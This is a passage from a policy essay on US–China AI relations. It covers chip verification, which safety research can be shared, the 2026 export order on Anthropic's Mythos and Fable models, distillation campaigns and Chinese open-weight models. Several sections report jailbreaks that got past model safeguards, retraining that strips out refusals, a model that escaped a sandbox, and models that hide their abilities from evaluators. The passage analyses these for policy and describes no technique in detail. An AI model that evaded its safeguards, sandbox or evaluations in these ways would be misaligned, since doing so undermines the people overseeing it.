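An agreement could also control the connections between chips. Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow limits on how much data chips can exchange and how quickly, to separate permitted use of existing models from banned training. Countries would then have a reason to join, because they could keep using their chips for as long as inspectors could verify what the chips were being used for.

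The limits would hinder training a model more than running it, because all the chips must repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights during training, whereas small groups of chips can answer users' questions independently. The illustrative model has a trillion weights, which take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Suppose its developer trains it in 400,000 steps over ten weeks, or about one step every 15 seconds. If inspectors limited the links between groups of chips to 10 gigabits a second, the exchange at each step would take about 27 minutes and the whole run more than 20 years.

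Developers could get around a limit on bandwidth by exchanging corrections less often. In small-scale experiments, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method trained models with about 500 times less communication. If it worked as well for the illustrative model, the exchanges would take only about two weeks, so inspectors would also have to keep each group of chips too small to hold a model in training. Traffic from later rounds of training is also harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of that time attempting tasks. The treaty's drafters leave better methods for monitoring chip use to future research.

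The table compares how much each method depends on the chip's maker with how close it is to use.

| Method | Dependence on the chip's maker | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Moderate, because chipmakers and factories must report what they produce | Feasible now for new chips, with no reliable count of existing ones |
| Signal delay | High | Demonstrated on H100s but not proven worldwide |
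| Records of training runs | High | At the research stage |
| Inspectors, cameras and gate checks | None | Possible within about two years if the host country agrees |
| Satellites and power use | None | Usable for finding large sites, weak on small ones and on what chips calculate |
| Limits on links between chips | Low, since inspectors can check the network equipment | Needs more research and testing |

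Export enforcement can move faster than a treaty because one government can order it alone. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that the United States could have in place in about a year. The methods that could be used soonest in an agreement with China are also the most intrusive, because they bring a rival's inspectors to the data centres.

Research on how to verify an agreement is easier to share than the access needed to verify one. Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety in which rivals could cooperate with little risk of improving each other's models or exposing secrets, and found verification among the most suitable. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which US and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty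 limiting the size of underground tests, but they had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. They ratified it in 1990, after adding new rules on verification. A similar experiment for AI could use a few hundred older chips in a neutral country, with one team trying to hide a training run and the other trying to detect it.

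## Models and safety know-how: what can be shared without sharing capability

Rivals can share research on counting chips or checking a training run fairly safely, because it does little to improve a model. Much other safety research does improve models, as a commentary from the US policy institute RAND, *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), explains. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they rated highly. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful, and it could teach the model Communist Party ideology just as well. A test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks can become training material for cyberattacks. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient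 designs, and these are especially valuable to developers short of chips.

### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues examine four risks of working with a rival on AI safety, and assess four areas of research for each risk. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It could reveal secrets unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

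| Area | Example | Main risk of joint work | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | Each side learns about the other's hardware and security | Checking only specific claims, with tools developed in the open |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Writing down only what both sides already know |
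| Infrastructure | Shared software or computers for safety experiments | A rival uses them to build better models, or tampers with them | Sharing general testing software instead of sensitive systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Each side learns how to draw out a dangerous ability | Keeping to less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't think rivals should avoid the harder two. Evaluations are harder partly because testers have to get a model's best performance out of it to find out the worst it can do, and the techniques they use can also make models more capable in ordinary use. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some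 developers now build the instruction into their products. A good test also lets someone who wants a dangerous ability measure their progress towards it.

The ranking rests on judgement and covers only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits. This is a serious limitation, because the areas that are easiest to share may do the least to make a particular model safer. A common definition of an incident helps two governments understand each other's alerts, but it doesn't prevent incidents. Better ways to find a dangerous ability or train it out of a model could prevent them, but a rival could also learn the most from these methods.

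Scientists already share a good deal without a government agreement. Bucknall and colleagues report that US and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017, China has also been the largest source of foreign co-authors on US papers about AI safety, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. A government agreement would therefore mainly affect work that companies and state laboratories keep private.

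### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without a code from detonating a nuclear weapon. It began fitting them to its weapons in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to do the same, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech.

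Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines why the United States shared nuclear safety technology in some cases and withheld it in others. Drawing on Ding, Bucknall and colleagues argue that sharing worked with the Soviet Union because both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

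Washington later withheld the locks from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after 2001. By then, newer locks were more complicated and built deep into the warhead so that tampering would disable it, which meant that explaining a lock required explaining part of the warhead. A speech was no longer enough, and American specialists would have had to work closely with their Chinese or Pakistani counterparts. RAND concludes that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered sharing in both cases, even though other circumstances favoured it.

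Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that scientific exchanges between the two countries followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. US and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on protecting nuclear material in the mid-1990s, but stopped a few years later when a congressional committee accused China of stealing US warhead designs.

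According to RAND, US officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over them, which could raise the overall risk. A rogue officer can't easily launch a warhead that is stored apart from its missile, so preventing an unauthorized launch depends much more on the lock once the two are joined.

RAND applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that giving Chinese developers "seatbelts and brakes" could help them drive faster and more dangerously. An army might trust a more reliable model with decisions it would otherwise leave to people, and the model could still fail in a crisis. The argument is strongest for uses China is avoiding because its models are unreliable. Where Chinese companies will deploy a model anyway, better safety measures are more likely to reduce the danger.

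### Twenty-five percent safer, two percent more capable

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, offers a rule of thumb for deciding which safety techniques to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Sheehan wants the two countries to work on safety in parallel and calls such technical discussions "delicate but doable".

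The rule sounds reasonable, but whether a trade is worthwhile depends on more than the two percentages. Suppose *p* is the chance that an accident with Chinese AI seriously harms the United States, *L* is the size of that harm, and *v* is what each 1% of extra Chinese capability costs the United States in the rivalry. If "25% safer" means that the chance of an accident falls by a quarter, sharing is worthwhile when

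0.25 × *pL* > 2*v*, or *v* < *pL* / 8.

If *L* is 1,000 and *p* is 1%, sharing makes sense only if *v* is below 1.25. If *p* is 0.1%, *v* has to be below 0.125. So two officials can agree that a technique is 25% safer and 2% more capable and still disagree about whether to share it, because one of them fears accidents more.

Making a model safer can also lead its owner to use it more, which can cancel the benefit. If a model fails 25% less often but its owner uses it for a third more tasks of the same kind, the expected number of failures is unchanged. If use grows by half, expected failures rise by 12.5%.

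Capability is hard to express as a percentage. A 2% improvement takes a model that scores 50% on a test to 51%, leaving almost as many mistakes as before, but it takes a model that scores 95% to 96.9%, which removes nearly two-fifths of its mistakes. Time may be a better measure. If capabilities double every four months, as McGuire estimates, a 2% gain takes about three and a half days. That is little to give up for a large gain in safety, but 20 such techniques would together amount to about ten weeks, a noticeable part of a US lead that Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most.

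Safety is even harder to measure because the worst failures are rare. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000, and a new technique cuts that rate by a quarter. To confirm the improvement by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), testers would need about 2.2 million tasks for each version of the model. They also could not test directly for a catastrophe that has never happened, and some models already hide their abilities from evaluators.

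The same technique can also have a different ratio of safety benefit to capability benefit in each country. A safety method that also saves compute is more useful to a Chinese company that can't buy enough chips than to a US company that can. The recipient might also have found the technique without help. RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most of what US researchers discover, but thinks that even a few months' delay could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up.

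Sheehan's rule is therefore most useful when the balance is so lopsided that rough estimates are enough. An agreed format for incident reports adds almost nothing to capability, while a new training method might add a lot. For doubtful cases, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead of technical details. RAND similarly favours topics such as risk management and incident reporting, where the United States could learn from China. When RAND was writing, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

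### When a model became a controlled export

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two AI models, partly because of a reported safety flaw and partly because of China. Both came from Anthropic's Mythos line, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had never released Mythos to the public, but in April it began giving vetted organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. 杨's *特朗普政府持续限制Anthropic最强模型Mythos，海外机构不可访问* reports that by June the programme had grown from 50 organisations to 150 in 15 countries.

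Chinese institutions were not among them. At a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access, and the company refused. According to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, the request alarmed officials at the US National Security Council, and other US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. The meeting was an unofficial dialogue of the kind that often prepares the way for government talks, so the request will have confirmed some people's fear that safety talks are a way to gain capability.

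But China could also have wanted Mythos for defence. The same model can find flaws for a bank that wants to fix them and for an intruder who wants to exploit them. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that Chinese officials privately feared someone would turn the model into a cyber weapon. Without sharing the model, Anthropic's partners can reduce that danger by repairing flaws in widely used software, which makes Chinese users who install the updates safer too.

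On 9 June Anthropic released a new version, Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 to the public. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also added restrictions to keep out Chinese AI companies, and that the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers.

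Fable shows how the seatbelt effect can work. Its safeguards made the model much harder to misuse and allowed Anthropic to offer it to hundreds of millions of people instead of a small vetted group.

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

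The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, alleged that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials had a second motive, concern about Chinese access to Mythos, which could have allowed China to copy the model through distillation.

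The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order's legal basis was partly a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using that rule to require licences for foreigners everywhere. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, five months before Washington restricted rented chips.

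Neither safety nor concern about China fully explains the order. It singled out foreigners, although a jailbreak is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal, and it included Canadians, which concern about China alone does not explain. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the changes in policy to several pressures, including anxiety about Chinese access and uncertainty about what the technology could do.

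The government began to lift the restrictions on 26 June, when it allowed some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. It removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The safety concern seems to have been real, since a technical fix was enough to bring Fable back. But Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic had no date for restoring access to its foreign partners.

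It is doubtful that the order made anyone much safer. When Anthropic repeated the reported attack, every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others can check it. The order may have done more to protect Mythos itself, whose abilities went well beyond the reported jailbreak. Withholding those abilities also encouraged substitutes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that companies in Tokyo and Beijing launched alternatives before the two weeks were over.

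The order's restrictions on access are its most awkward part for safety cooperation, because a Chinese expert would have needed a US export licence just to ask Fable questions to test its safeguards.

Some of the safety know-how became available abroad anyway, because Anthropic published it. The company explained how its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get past a wide margin before it reaches anything dangerous. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to find and use. A Chinese company could adopt both ideas without learning how to build Mythos, much as Soviet engineers could learn from McNaughton's speech. It would learn far more from the classifiers' training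 data or a working jailbreak, which is why companies keep those secret.

### Distillation and the cost of answering questions

Safety researchers learn about a model by asking it questions, and a competitor can copy it the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many could have looked like ordinary heavy users' accounts.

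The accusations grew in June, when Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. The same month, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba operation alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

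These figures measure how hard the companies tried, not how much they gained. The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures did not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. In the *Global Times* article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the industry researcher Tian Feng called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Beijing also threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to hold back Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

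Anthropic treats distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because it thinks the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is plausible. A distiller collects a model's answers, which do not include a classifier that runs beside the model. The argument also supports sharing safety know-how, because if Chinese companies are acquiring US capabilities without the safeguards, the United States has more reason to help them build their own.

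The dispute makes such help harder to offer. Confirming the 25% improvement described earlier would take about 4.4 million test tasks across the two versions of the model, more than a quarter of the number of exchanges cited in Anthropic's February accusation. To the developer, a foreign inspector running that many tests would look much like a distiller. The agencies report that Chinese companies also try to extract models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Safety researchers want to read that reasoning because it can reveal a plan to misbehave, but hiding it from distillers also keeps it from outside researchers.

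The accused companies are also the ones US developers would most need to talk to. Of the six, Z.AI made the model that helped Hugging Face contain the July intrusion, and Moonshot made the model that bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. The nuclear laboratories' experience in the late 1990s suggests that accusations of theft can end an exchange even when it is about safety.

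Each developer could lower the risk by running an agreed test on its own models, so that no outsider collects the answers, but the other side would then have to trust the reported result. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure testing environments that keep the test questions private, which would at least stop a developer from training its model to pass. Such arrangements are less needed for testing Chinese models, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of them, and US researchers can download and test those as much as they like. Chinese researchers can study the best US models only while a US company, and sometimes the US government, allows it.

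## Chinese open-weight models and what export controls still do for safety

Anyone who can download a Chinese model to test it can also misuse it. This weakens a long-standing argument for supporting both AI safety and export controls. The argument is that the controls slow China down and widen the US lead, and US companies can then use part of that lead to take precautions.

On this argument, the US lead gives companies time to make their models safer. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire put the lead at eight months. If a US company spends three of those months testing a new model and fixing what it finds, five are left. McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, so the same delay would leave 15 or 21. Neither the testing nor the tighter controls would require an agreement with Beijing.

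Delaying a dangerous model's release can leave defenders more time to prepare than delaying its training. Suppose a US company can finish training such a model in January, and a Chinese company will match it in September. If the US company trains the model on time but holds back its release until April, selected defenders can use it from January and have eight months to prepare for the Chinese version. If it finishes training only in April, they have five. Either delay might also hold up the Chinese version by a month, until October, if Chinese developers learn partly by distilling US models.

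The argument that export controls give US companies time for safety work holds only if the US lead is real, the companies use it for that work, and no one else gains dangerous capabilities in the meantime. Export controls do not make companies use the time for safety. Anthropic chose to delay a training run in November 2026, but a company that waits three months could fall behind another US company even if it stays five months ahead of China.

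Open-weight models make it much harder to keep dangerous abilities under US control. Once a Chinese company publishes a capable model, anyone can keep a copy, run it and remove its safeguards, regardless of which chips China is allowed to buy.

### Running a published model

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so three could hold the model, and a standard server has eight. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much larger, at 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). It would need at least 20 H200s, which is still less than 3% of the roughly 760 at which Washington's rule on rented compute begins to apply. The rule also covers only customers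 from China and other restricted countries, so a criminal group elsewhere could rent the chips without breaking it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban users or improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded. The same is true of open-weight models from US companies, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, but the Chinese models matter more here because they are more capable.

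### How far behind the Chinese models are

Independent estimates of the gap in 2026 range from four to eight months, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Before the May 2026 summit | China and the United States in AI generally | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models since January, on an index of many tests | 4 months on average |
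| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, on CAISI's own set of tests | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models, in cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | After GLM-5.3's release | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models, on an index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

The research group Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Alibaba, for example, offers its largest Qwen models only as an online service, without releasing their weights.

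The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese and American models directly. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and gave it nine tests of cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. It then used the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A 400-point advantage in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points better should solve about 91%. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

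The choice of tests makes a large difference. On a public test of fixing real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai may have prepared its model for the public test, or the private test may better distinguish between strong models.

AISI tested only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks have no defenders. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6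 to 10 months.

The gap between Chinese and US models can look very different in months than in test scores. In July, Shen quoted analysts who thought Kimi K3 could bring the gap down to weeks. Four days later, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model had scored 32% in a joint US and British test, against an average of 76% for the top US models. The test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. CAISI found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had scored 21% in an earlier CAISI assessment. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 41% in that same assessment. Kimi K3 therefore scored less than half the leaders' average, but was perhaps only a few months behind them.

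The most alarming comparison is between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On 20 November, two congressional committees cited this finding in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) and concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

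However, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from August, that makes it comparable to the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true if GLM-5.3 shares Mythos Preview's most worrying skill but is weaker across a wider range of tests. A test by the security firm Irregular fits this reading. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model but still below the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

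All these estimates except McGuire's rely on release dates, so they understate the lead of a US company that uses a model internally for months before releasing it. But defenders outside the company can't prepare with a model that nobody outside has seen, so the release date is the right one for measuring how long they have to prepare.

### Tests of the safeguards

Chinese models have safeguards, but testers found large gaps in them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI, without giving a reason, gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models.

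GLM-5.3's safeguards were not much of an obstacle either. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers used a simple trick.

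Better refusals would help against careless or unskilled users, but would do little against anyone who downloads the weights and retrains the model to stop refusing. The House committees say this retraining costs a few thousand dollars in compute. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

### What the controls still limit

Supporters of export controls can reply that chips still determine how large a model China can train. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI used about 11 times as many for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which was released nearly six months earlier, in August 2025.

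Distillation probably explains part of this. Asia Times also credits two designs that save compute. One activates only part of the model for each query, and the other focuses it on the most relevant parts of a text. Brundage and Werner argue that the controls pushed Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently but still slowed China down overall. The controls seem better at keeping China from getting ahead than at keeping it from following a few months behind.

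The supply of chips also limits how many copies of a model China can run. McGuire expected that in 2026 China would produce about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms, though Chinese companies also import, rent and smuggle chips. Moonshot said demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its chips to the limit, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

This limit matters mainly for dangers that involve running many copies of a model. A criminal planning a cyberattack might need only one copy of Kimi K3, which takes about 20 chips. A company that wanted 10,000 copies to do AI research around the clock would need about 200,000. Export controls can therefore slow automated research that might lead to a loss of control in China, and they can limit the Chinese state's large-scale use of AI, but they cannot keep a small group from using a published model.

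Finally, the controls can delay the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Brundage and Werner say the controls are "only postponing the inevitable", meaning a world in which China has very powerful AI, but postponement is valuable if people use the time. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members used theirs to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

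The time is getting short, though. If the gap is four to seven months, as AISI estimates, rather than McGuire's eight, delaying training by three months leaves defenders one to four months before an open-weight version arrives. The gap narrowed while the controls were in force, but it might have narrowed faster without them, so the narrowing doesn't prove that they failed.

Export controls may even encourage companies to publish weights. A Chinese company that lacks the chips to serve customers around the world can let them run the model on their own chips. If this is an important motive, looser controls might lead to fewer open-weight releases but stronger models.

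### The debate over banning Chinese models

The US government has considered restricting Chinese models at home since at least 2025, when the Commerce Department examined putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List of companies that face special export restrictions. The idea returned in July 2026 with Kimi K3. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* reports that officials then looked for ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them, including security warnings and rules on government purchases.

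That article says a listing would effectively block American access, but CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face even though its developer, Z.ai, is on the list. The list mainly restricts what US companies may supply to Z.ai.

By mid-October the US still had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a mix of government procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for US alternatives. A bill in Congress would promote US open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November MacCarthy expected the debate to reopen after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, because Nvidia had been a leading defender of open-weight models.

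The House committees compare Chinese AI with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. US carriers kept buying the equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An AI model could be harder to remove, because companies can rename it, modify it and build it into other products. The committees obtained information from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that Chinese models were already in wide use across the economy. They also found that no US open-weight model could compete at the same price and performance.

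Price is the main practical argument against a ban. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models that the two Chinese models roughly matched or trailed. Chinese commentators also expect a ban to hurt the United States. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes experts who call the idea a sign of fear about losing "technological hegemony" and say it would not stop China's progress.

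It is harder to settle whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, defended open models at the UN Security Council in September by citing the help his company got from a Chinese model. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

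A US ban would do almost nothing to prevent misuse. Criminals in the United States would ignore it, and it would not have protected the South Korean banks. It could, however, reduce US dependence on Chinese suppliers and the risk of hidden flaws in the models US companies use.

### Why China publishes weights, and when it holds back

Chinese companies publish their models' weights largely to win users. Foreign customers can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending data to China. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say Chinese companies released open weights to embed their models widely at home and abroad.

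The Chinese government supports the strategy. According to the House committees, the State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote about using cheap exports to tie foreign users to Chinese technology. Openness also has diplomatic value. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few US companies would otherwise dominate.

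But Chinese companies don't publish everything immediately. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security companies examined the model, and Z.ai then released it under a licence that allows almost any use. Two weeks is much less than the months that Glasswing's members had with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues found the safeguards weak afterwards. Still, without any agreement with Washington, a Chinese company had accepted that a dangerous ability can be a reason to delay a release.

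The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The motive for both could be profit or competitive advantage rather than concern about misuse. For preventing misuse, the motive would matter less than whether the weights stayed private.

### Open weights in the safety talks

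Bessent wants the talks to keep dangerous models from "non-state actors." Publishing such a model's weights makes it available to all of them, so an agreement on when not to publish seems an obvious thing to discuss.

MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be a mistake to press Beijing to restrict open-weight models, because China would see the request as a backdoor attempt to hold back its AI industry. They add that the United States does not restrict its own open-weight models, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them for their "geostrategic value". The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly does not cover open-weight models either.

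Even a rule that applied equally to both countries would affect them unequally. Suppose neither country's companies could publish a model able to build complete cyberattacks. The rule would barely affect the United States, whose best models are already closed, but Chinese companies would lose their main way of competing with those models. In the earlier safety deal's terms, *k* might be 0 for Washington and 1.5 for Beijing, and the deal would then need a patience of 0.88 instead of 0.50. Other countries share the suspicion. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

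MacCarthy and Schonander would rather have the two countries work together to secure open-weight models. Nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that survive retraining by a user. A method for building them would add little to a model's abilities and would let Chinese companies keep publishing open-weight models, so it is a good candidate for sharing. But it may take years to find, and the models are already dangerous.

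Open weights make cooperation more necessary, because only the developer or its government can prevent a model from becoming available to everyone, by deciding not to publish it. But limits on publication are still no easier to separate from the rivalry, since Chinese companies compete by publishing their models.

Open-weight models do make testing easier to separate from the US–China contest, since both governments can test the same published file without inspectors. Notification before a release could also help. If Beijing told Washington two weeks ahead that a model like GLM-5.3 was coming, and which kinds of software it was good at attacking, defenders in both countries could start fixing that software without the company having to give up its plans or its customers.

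## What the US–China talks of 2024 to 2026 show

In September 2026 the US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which could carry a warning about a model like GLM-5.3. The agreement came out of one of six meetings since May 2024 at which the two countries' leaders or officials discussed AI. Washington changed its chip controls repeatedly over the same period, so the meetings are a rough test of whether chip disputes hurt safety cooperation. If they do, the talks should have gone worst when the disputes were most severe.

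### Geneva and Lima, 2024

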